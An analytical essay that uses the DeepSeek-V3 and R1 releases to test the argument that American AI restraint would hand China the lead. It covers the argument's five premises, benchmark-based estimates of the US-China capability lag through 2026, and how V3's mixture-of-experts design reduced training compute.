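# DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a test of the claim that AI restraint would hand the lead to China

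## The restraint argument and the two DeepSeek releases

The Chinese company DeepSeek released two large language models, DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best American models of the time on standard tests, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million. Before these releases, people who opposed slowing or regulating advanced AI in the United States had often made what is called here the restraint argument, that China would not slow down too and so would gain the advantage. Race advocates accept this argument and want the US to keep or raise its pace. Restraint advocates think the US can or should slow down, regulate, or seek an agreement with China. Both camps said the releases proved them right.

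DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. Specialists already knew the company by the end of 2024. That November it had released a preview of R1 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-preview on several tests of mathematics and problem solving, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. V3 followed the day after Christmas and drew little notice outside the field. DeepSeek then released R1, which it announced as "on par with OpenAI-o1" (DeepSeek, 2025), along with a free public chatbot.

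A week later, on Monday 27 January, the chatbot was the top-rated free app in Apple's US store, as Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) reported. Shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17% that day. The fall wiped out $589 billion, the largest one-day loss of value in US stock market history and more than twice the previous record of about $279 billion, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Investors reasoned, as Froman (2025) explained in *DeepSeek*, that if a Chinese upstart could imitate the American giants with mostly lesser chips, then Nvidia and the rest of the American AI industry were overvalued. Prices recovered part of the loss within days. The crash is weak evidence of how close China was, because it reflected investors' surprise, and the cost figure that alarmed them had been in a public report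 for a month.

### How such a model comes about

Developers build a model like V3 in stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word (a "token") in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct predictions slightly more likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token.

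Training a model takes compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. People measure it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, nearly all of them for pretraining, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips that ran for a little under two months. Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. A country short of chips can make up for some of the shortage by using them more efficiently.

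Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the better-scoring ones more likely. The program can compare a mathematics answer with the known one or run code against a set of tests, so nobody has to write out a worked solution. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 are reasoning models, which means that reinforcement learning has trained them to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. R1 is V3's pretrained base with further training, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains.

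Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run the models on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their best models but did not release the parameters. DeepSeek also explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation that passes some of one model's abilities on to another.

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a cut-down chip designed to comply with the first version of US export controls. The US government introduced those controls in October 2022, restricting the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and has tightened them since. It banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

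### Five premises

In a hearing or an opinion column the restraint argument usually takes one sentence. Spelled out, it needs at least five claims:

1. Rules or pauses would slow American developers materially.
2. China is close enough behind to pass them in the time lost.
3. China would keep up its pace if the US slowed.
4. China would not restrain itself to a comparable degree.
5. Being passed by China is worse than the risks that caution would reduce.

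Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is a claim about ability, that Chinese developers could keep improving at the same rate without a leader whose papers they could read and whose products they could study. Premise 4 is a claim about will, that the Chinese government and Chinese companies would not choose to hold back if the Americans did, either from their own worries about the technology or under an agreement. If China were eager to race but could only follow, premise 4 would be true and premise 3 false, and an American slowdown would slow China as well.

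The argument needs all five premises, so a restraint advocate only has to refute one. But the premises come in degrees, and how true each one is depends on the kind of restraint. A law requiring safety tests before release might delay developers by weeks, while a moratorium on training delays them for as long as it lasts. If Chinese models reach a given level of capability two years after US models, the testing law would not threaten the US lead, but a three-year moratorium might, depending on premises 3 and 4. One can therefore accept the restraint argument against one proposal and reject it against another. Much of the public debate neither distinguishes between kinds of regulation nor estimates how much delay each would cause and how far behind China is.

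### What people said before DeepSeek

The argument that restraint would hand China the lead in AI is older than ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critic's history of the argument, traces it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American work in areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. By 2024 the argument had become a campaign slogan against SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

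The best-known statement from an AI developer is more guarded than its reputation suggests. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, and Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published the exchange in full. Altman had opened by suggesting that the government might license and test models above some threshold of capability. Senator Peter Welch, who wanted a new agency for the job, asked what dangers such an agency would bring. Altman named a burden that only large companies could carry, and the danger that "you slow down American industry" in such a way that China or someone else makes faster progress. Moments later Welch compared licensing AI to licensing nuclear reactors, and Altman called it "a great analogy". The second danger Altman named is a conditional form of premise 1, that bad rules could slow the industry enough to matter. He did not say how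 far behind he thought China was.

The senators were blunter than the witness. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said of a proposed six-month moratorium that "the world won't wait" and that America had adversaries who were moving ahead. Cory Booker said that nobody was pausing and that "this thing is a race". Both asserted premise 4, and neither gave evidence about China. A second witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, distinguished research, which he said has to continue if the US is to keep pace with foreign rivals, from releasing a system to a hundred million people without outside review. This distinction is necessary for assessing premise 1, because a rule against such releases need not hold back research.

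Three weeks later Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the argument without reservation. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. He argued that China's rulers see AI as a tool for controlling their population and mean to spread it wherever they build phone networks or lend money. His remedy was to follow Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War, "We win, they lose", and let American companies build AI as fast and aggressively as they can. He also knew the argument could sway people in Washington. In remarks that July, reported by Fortune (2023), he said that once China came up there, policymakers' attitude turned into "we need to beat the Chinese".

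Nearly all of the essay's China section is about premises 4 and 5. It takes premises 2 and 3 for granted, without estimating the lag or explaining how Chinese labs make progress. Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen argues that a ban on AI would be futile because the technology is "math and code", which anyone can learn for free from courses, papers and open-source software, and that it will be everywhere, like air. He also wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. If that picture is right, American advances reach China almost as soon as they happen. The lag will then be short whatever Congress does, which supports premise 2, but Chinese progress will depend a good deal on American progress, which weakens premise 3.

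Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied in *Foreign Affairs* the same month. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* quoted Altman's warning, called such fears overblown, and mainly disputed premises 2 and 3. Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI. Chinese researchers who had spoken to them and Jenny Xiao thought their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The article also disputed headlines that had suggested otherwise. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021, had impressed Western reporters with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it reached that count by combining a series of models. The search company Baidu showed only prerecorded examples when it launched its answer to ChatGPT.

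They disputed premise 3, arguing that Chinese labs advanced largely by reproducing and adjusting research from abroad. They compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did. Hardware was further evidence of this dependence on foreign technology. Among the Chinese models they had studied, 17 ran on Nvidia chips and only three on Chinese ones.

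They also wrote that Chinese developers already worked under far stricter rules than American ones. A draft regulation of April 2023 would have held developers responsible for the accuracy of all their training data, and censorship restricted them further. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine would recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

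The "two or three years" estimate came from conversations, and Ding himself gave a different figure that month. In the interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he said that Chinese labs had needed about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on benchmarks. The first figure is a judgement about the whole field, while the second covers a single catch-up. Still, a year's difference is large when the dispute is over whether a six-month pause is safe. Ding also said that Chinese labs followed because the leading ones were inside companies like Alibaba and Tencent and had to show commercial results. They therefore funded a line of research only after someone else had shown that it worked. DeepSeek, which was funded by a hedge fund, was under less of that pressure, which is one reason to be careful about assuming that the 2023 picture still held in 2025.

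Ding (2023) went further that September in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water", and that the American lead should endure.

### What the episode could test

None of these people made a dated forecast, so their expectations have to be inferred from what they wrote. If the race advocates were right, Chinese labs should have been months behind the frontier (the most capable models publicly available at a given date) and catching up. A Chinese lab should also eventually have reached a new capability first, because a country can't take the lead if it can only follow others.

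If the lag that Toner, Xiao and Ding reported had held steady, the best Chinese model at the end of 2024 would have been about as good as the best American model of 2021 or 2022. DeepSeek reported results for V3 comparable to those of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Even with a generous discount for DeepSeek's choice of tests, the estimate was a bad guide to 2025, though Toner, Xiao and Ding had allowed that China's progress might improve. They also expected Chinese advances to resemble earlier American ones and to run on American-designed chips, and the two releases fit those expectations better. R1 came after OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and V3 ran on Nvidia chips.

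Both sides could therefore find support for their predictions in the same releases. The race advocates' case was strongest on premise 2 and the restraint advocates' on premise 3. These findings are compatible, because a lag can be short when the follower is good at following. Fast following, which means reaching a capability soon after someone else has shown that it is possible and how to achieve it, produces this mixture of evidence.

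These are also the premises the episode bears on most directly. Premise 2 can partly be checked against the record, because the models have release dates and scores, and outsiders could download and test the Chinese ones. Premise 3 is harder to check because it concerns what would happen if the US slowed, and the US did not slow. How DeepSeek developed its models still provides indirect evidence. A lab that works from other people's published methods or models would lose much more if those stopped coming than a lab that finds the methods itself.

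The releases did not test premise 1, because no American rule was holding back a frontier developer in a way that could be measured against DeepSeek's progress. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the day R1 came out. The episode does offer some indirect evidence from China. DeepSeek got close to the frontier even though, according to Toner, Xiao and Ding, China's rules for chatbots were much heavier than America's. This counts against their expectation that the rules would be a real impediment, and equally against the view that regulation is bound to make a country lose its place. But it doesn't settle much, because Beijing softened the April 2023 draft before it took effect, as Ding had predicted, and the Chinese rules mostly concern what a chatbot may tell the public. A licence to train or a cap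 on capability would restrict developers in a different way.

The releases provide almost no evidence about premise 4. DeepSeek is one private company, so what it published in the winter of 2024 cannot show what the Chinese government would accept in a negotiation, or how it would respond to American restraint, which it had never seen.

The DeepSeek releases cannot test premise 5, because it compares two harms and no benchmark score measures either. Andreessen could easily rank Chinese dominance as the greater danger partly because he dismissed the other one, calling the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error". Someone who thinks that danger is real will weigh the two harms differently, with or without the DeepSeek releases.

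People also disagree about how much it would matter if China took the lead. Ding testified that long-run economic strength depends more on spreading a technology through the whole economy than on inventing it first. When he sorted the measures in a 2020 innovation index, China's average world rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading new technology, compared with America's 26.9. On that view, a Chinese lab could top the leaderboard for a while without much changing. Many race advocates have military power in mind, however, and Ding added that his argument applies less there, since being first may matter more.

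## How far behind the United States China was, and is

Premise 2 of the restraint argument is that China is close enough behind to pass American developers in the time a rule or a pause would cost them. Estimates of the distance vary wildly. In 2026 alone, people who follow the field put it at a couple of weeks, four months, eight months, a year and a half, and 3%. Several of these can be right at once, because people use "the gap" for at least four different things:

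- the lag, which is how long ago an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model;
- the difference in benchmark score between the two countries' best models on a given day;
- the distance between the best Chinese model and American models that exist but that the public can't use;
- the time to match, which is how long Chinese developers will need to reach the level of today's best American model.

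The lag can, at least in principle, be measured from past results, while the time to match is a forecast. The two are equal only if Chinese models now improve as fast as American models did over the same range of capability. Suppose American models gain 20 points a year on some scale, Chinese models gain 10, and the best Chinese model is 10 points behind the best American one. The lag is then six months, but Chinese models will need a year to reach the current American level.

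### R1 by the calendar

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 and released the full version to ChatGPT users on 5 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 therefore lagged by 130 days if it only matched the preview, and by about six weeks if it matched the full o1, as DeepSeek said it did. On 20 December OpenAI had also announced a successor, o3, and shown its test results, though it did not release the model until 16 April 2025. When R1 came out, nobody could say how far China was behind o3, because no Chinese model had matched it.

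Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, which helps to choose between the estimates of four months and six weeks. It gives 136.6 to o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview, 142.7 to the full o1, and 139.3 to R1. A straight line between the two OpenAI models' scores, plotted by release date (Epoch AI uses 17 December for o1), reaches R1's score around 25 October, which makes the lag about three months. But the margin of error on R1's score runs from 136.9 to 141.2, most of the gap between the two OpenAI models, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

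Even a four-month gap was short for the time. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, had said early in 2024 that China was at least two years behind in generative AI, and a Fortune (2024) report from a Shanghai AI conference that July came to the same conclusion. Miles Brundage, who had recently left a senior policy job at OpenAI, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025 that Western companies had held a significant lead with GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that R1 had followed o1 "pretty quickly".

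*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published that January by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a longer figure for V3. He wrote that it came close to the performance of US models seven to ten months older. His main comparison was with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he counted from when it was trained, some months before its release in June 2024. The gap between the two releases was six months. Amodei was arguing for export controls, and it helped his case if V3 was only as good as one would expect a Chinese model to be by then. Still, his figure is compatible with the three months for R1. American companies had been developing ordinary language models like V3 for years, but their first reasoning models were only four months old when R1, also a reasoning model, came out.

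DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and the update scored 141.8, slightly below the December 2024 version of o1. In a later version of Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, has 146.5 points against 147.3 for o3. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026, has 148.2. By these scores, a Chinese model passed o3 about nine months after its release and thirteen months after its announcement. The margins of error overlap, so the true date could be earlier. Still, anyone who concluded from R1 that China would draw level in 2025 was wrong. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary first published that April, predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year.

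### Seven months on average

Epoch AI's index gives each model a single capability number. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. A program adjusts all these numbers together until they predict the observed scores as well as possible. Because models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, the index can place GPT-4 from March 2023 (about 126) and GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) on one scale.

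Every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American by this measure. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. R1, the release that alarmed investors, came 130 days after o1-mini, a gap about as short as that minimum. The lag has varied too much within three years for policy to treat it as constant.

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models of 2026 with the best closed ones and found that the open-weight models, which were mostly Chinese, lagged by four months on average, or eight points. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gave the same four-month figure, citing a Mozilla report.

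The American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so an eight-point gap would suggest a lag of nearly seven months rather than four. One reason for the mismatch is that scores jump when new models are released. If a Chinese model in June matches the best American model from February, the lag is four months, but an American release in May may already have raised the top score by eight points. Dividing a score gap by the average rate of progress therefore doesn't give the lag in months.

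### How the US government measures the lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the May update to R1, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. V3.1 was the best of the three, but the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark that measured performance. The gap was largest in software engineering and computer security, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

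In a score table that CAISI published that December, the gap between R1 and GPT-5 varied widely by test. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, R1 scored 87.5% and GPT-5 89.8%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software bugs, R1 scored 25.4% and GPT-5 63.0%. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, R1 scored 16.7% and GPT-5 73.5%. These figures do not show how far behind R1 was when it was released, because GPT-5 came out almost seven months later and CAISI included no American model from January 2025. V3.1, released two weeks after GPT-5, is a fairer comparison. It did much better than R1 on SWE-Bench Verified, with 54.8%, but scored only 40.0% on Cybench.

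The first evaluation gave differences in score. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) went on to give a lag in months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both around two months old. On CAISI's set it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. These are some of CAISI's scores, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the best American model in the test:

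| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security challenges | 32% | 71% |

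The last three were not in DeepSeek's report, and they are where V4 Pro did worst.

To get one number out of such a table, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an unknown ability θ and each task as an exam question with an unknown difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). If one model's θ is higher than another's, its odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI fits all the θs and δs together and scales them so that a model rated 200 points higher has three times the odds.

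V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds about 12 times as high (3^2.3). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time.

The percentage gap produced by the same 460 points depends on how hard the task is. Where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, the model predicts 58% for GPT-5.5, a gap of 48 percentage points. Where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, the model predicts 99% for GPT-5.5, a gap of nine points. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and from 10 to 15% over the year before. The Chinese models did improve, but a percentage gap also shrinks when both sides approach the top of a test.

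Finally, CAISI converts the scores into months. It plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line through each country's successive record-holders. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. American models took about eight and a half months to gain the 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error on V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, changes the lag by only about two weeks. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, since one set gives a lag of two months and another gives eight.

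### Objections to the eight months

Critics have objected to that choice. PortBench is CAISI's own benchmark and is not public, so DeepSeek can't check the result. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* thought V4 Pro was probably well tuned to public tests, but also offered the less charitable explanation that American models win on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". That suspicion has some basis, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and in its announcement of the 2025 evaluation the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates".

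However, there is a good reason to keep tests private. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and close variants of them leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes such tuning as standard at a remarkable number of labs, and notes that Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, has an extra motive because benchmark rankings move its share price. *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, an essay on how to read such scores, raises the possibility that Chinese models generalise less well to new tasks. If so, public tests will overstate their abilities.

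CAISI also fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a private foundation, so its weak showing does not depend on PortBench. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, estimated a similar average lag using a different method.

CAISI's weighting of the benchmarks is harder to defend. It counts five fields equally, but two of them, computer security and abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark each in the V4 Pro results, so two of the nine tests made up two fifths of the total. V4 Pro did badly on both. CAISI also ran only part of the security test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with the statistical model itself. Other reasonable weightings might have produced a lag of six months, or of ten.

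Test conditions also affect scores. When CAISI later tested another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, it used a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai, because the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI ran V4 Pro at DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. But all models used the same basic agent software and had the same budget, and some might have gained more than others from a better set-up.

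Finally, the method assumes that ability is one-dimensional. A country's models can be level in one field and a year behind in another, and an average hides the difference. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. In computer security it matched Opus 4.6 of February, a lag of a little over four months. The drop from eight months to six is real progress if the two tests are comparable, but the July assessment left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest fields.

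### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead was gone

The closest thing to a second DeepSeek moment came a month later, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol a week before K3 was announced, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 five weeks before.

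Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. It quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months. His report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

Independent tests gave a much more mixed picture. K3 led a ranking of web page code based on human preference, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. The Decoder noted that no Chinese model had led that ranking before. The same article reported that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in Epoch AI's testing, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%.

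K3 did worse in computer security. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it together with CAISI within a week of the announcement. In one test, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to build working attacks using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while The Decoder reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 did so in none.

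The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the one success is little evidence of how K3 would perform against well-guarded systems.

This assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall security score is based only on the browser test. The testers had also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure the most the models could do. That is the right way to compare national capability, but customers could not have bought the models in that form. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a lag of two weeks.

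In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explained why the headlines and the tests differed so much. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 measured vision or work as an agent. None measured computer security, biology or the handling of very long texts, and they included little serious mathematics. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose index ranked K3 third in the world, also gives heavy weight to agent work and short coding tasks. On that index K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

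Epoch AI's scale gave a different answer. Scaling01 used the results available to calculate a provisional score of 155.5 for K3, between those of two OpenAI models released in February and March, which makes the lag 4.4 to 5.3 months. *On Kimi K3*, a long review by thezvi, pointed out that K3's unofficial score lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so the improvement was large but about what one would have predicted.

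The same essay also estimated the time to match Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not offer to the general public. Its score, converted from Anthropic's own figures, is about 161 points. If Moonshot and Z.ai keep to their trends, they will reach that level in the last days of December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. The trend for all the leading Chinese models reaches it in March 2027, after eleven months. These forecasts extend straight lines through a few data points, and the Mythos score is itself an estimate. Still, the definition makes a large difference, since the same author, using the same index in the same week, estimated a lag of about five months and a time to match of nine to eleven months.

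Mythos Preview also gives some idea of how far Chinese models trail those the public can't use. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser test. The best publicly available American model in that table, GPT-5.5, scored 40.7%, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Comparing GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview instead of GPT-5.5 nearly doubles the gap. On other tasks, the switch adds almost nothing, because GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at rewriting programs and better at the general security challenges. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos since 24 February, six weeks before anyone outside the company officially heard of it.

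### The estimates to the end of 2026

In the week after K3's announcement, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that China trailed the US by six to 18 months, and blamed a shortage of compute, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). The head of a company that wants more chips has a reason to blame compute, but he also had commercial reasons to claim parity. The lower end of his range agrees with the measured lags, while the upper end is longer than any lag in Epoch AI's record. The upper end would be less surprising if he was forecasting how long China would need to match US models, or guessing at what American labs have not released.

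Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap again in one of the fields where it had been widest. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the browser test, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. K3 had reached 32% in the British and American test a month earlier. GLM-5.3 was also slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Z.ai ran these tests itself, and results on this benchmark vary with the set-up, so the 54.4% is not directly comparable with CAISI's 57.2% for Mythos Preview. If Z.ai's score is even roughly right, China needed far less than eleven months to come near Mythos Preview in this one skill.

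By October, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put China's shortfall in scores at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under tighter chip rules and a crackdown on distillation. The two figures are compatible because the 3% is a score difference on a past date and the nine months is a possible future lag.

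The systematic measurements for 2026 put the lag at four to eight months on broad sets of tests, though it is shorter for web page code and longer for hard mathematics. The two-week lag reported in headlines came from counting the days between releases and assuming the models were equal. The lag of two or three years that Chinese researchers reported in 2023 is out of date.

### The gap that premise 2 needs

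If the US stops or slows at some date, its lead lasts until Chinese developers reach the level it had then. The lag only approximates that time. It underestimates the time if Chinese models improve more slowly than American ones have, as they do on scaling01's trend lines, and overestimates it if they improve faster. Passing the US would take longer than matching it, because Chinese developers would still have to find the next advance themselves.

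The right American model to compare with China's depends on the kind of restraint. A moratorium on training would freeze developers' best models, including unreleased ones, so the relevant target is higher than anything in a public ranking. A law that only delays releases would not change how capable those models are, but it would make the public lag look shorter. If American companies hold back a finished model for two months of testing, a Chinese model released in the meantime appears two months closer without being any better. Scaling01 suspected that something like this had happened with K3, because OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back stronger models while the legal position on releasing them was unclear.

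On these numbers, premise 2 fails for a rule that delays American developers by a few weeks, because every broad measurement puts their lead at more than that. For a halt of a year or longer, the premise holds on most of the estimates, provided that Chinese developers keep up their pace throughout.

That proviso is premise 3, and no measurement of today's gap can settle it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the thing to estimate is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down. They divide the abilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the US, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. A six-month lag is compatible with almost any division between the two.

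## How cheaply V3 was trained, and what the $5.6 million left out

If any Chinese capability is homegrown, it should be visible in V3, because DeepSeek trained the model on a modest number of restricted chips and described the engineering in detail. The low cost also matters, because if a Chinese lab could match GPT-4o with a small fraction of the usual compute, America's chip advantage would protect its lead much less than people had assumed, and slowing down would be riskier. Whether the low cost supports that conclusion depends on what the $5.6 million covers and how fast training costs were already falling.

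### How V3 saved compute

Most of a large language model's parameters are in feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In a "dense" model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, every token passes through all of them. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 58 of its 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward block with 256 small ones, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Every token also passes through one shared expert, which handles common knowledge. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* calculates that the selectable experts hold 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses one in 32 of those 653 billion, or about 20 billion, plus most of the other 18 billion. The total is close to the 37 billion that DeepSeek reports.

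This design reduces the computation needed for training. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's own engineers, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), count 250 billion operations to train V3 on one token, compared with 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 needs fewer operations per token than the Alibaba model even though it is more than nine times as large.

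If the router in a mixture-of-experts model sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a score adjustment that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the adjustment is lowered slightly for overloaded experts and raised slightly for underused ones. This keeps the chips busy with less harm to the model's quality, though it doesn't directly reduce the number of operations.

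Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory V3 needs. To generate each new token, a model usually uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, cached for every earlier token. V3 caches one compressed list per token and derives both from it. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 9 gigabytes instead of 66 for a text of 128,000 tokens. The saving comes mostly when people use the model, so it contributes little to the low training cost, but it matters a lot for a reasoning model, which writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

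Compression normally loses information, yet DeepSeek reported that this form of attention beat the standard one. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, find that surprising. They suspect the gain came from a change DeepSeek made at the same time to how the model encodes word order. DeepSeek did not report testing that change separately.

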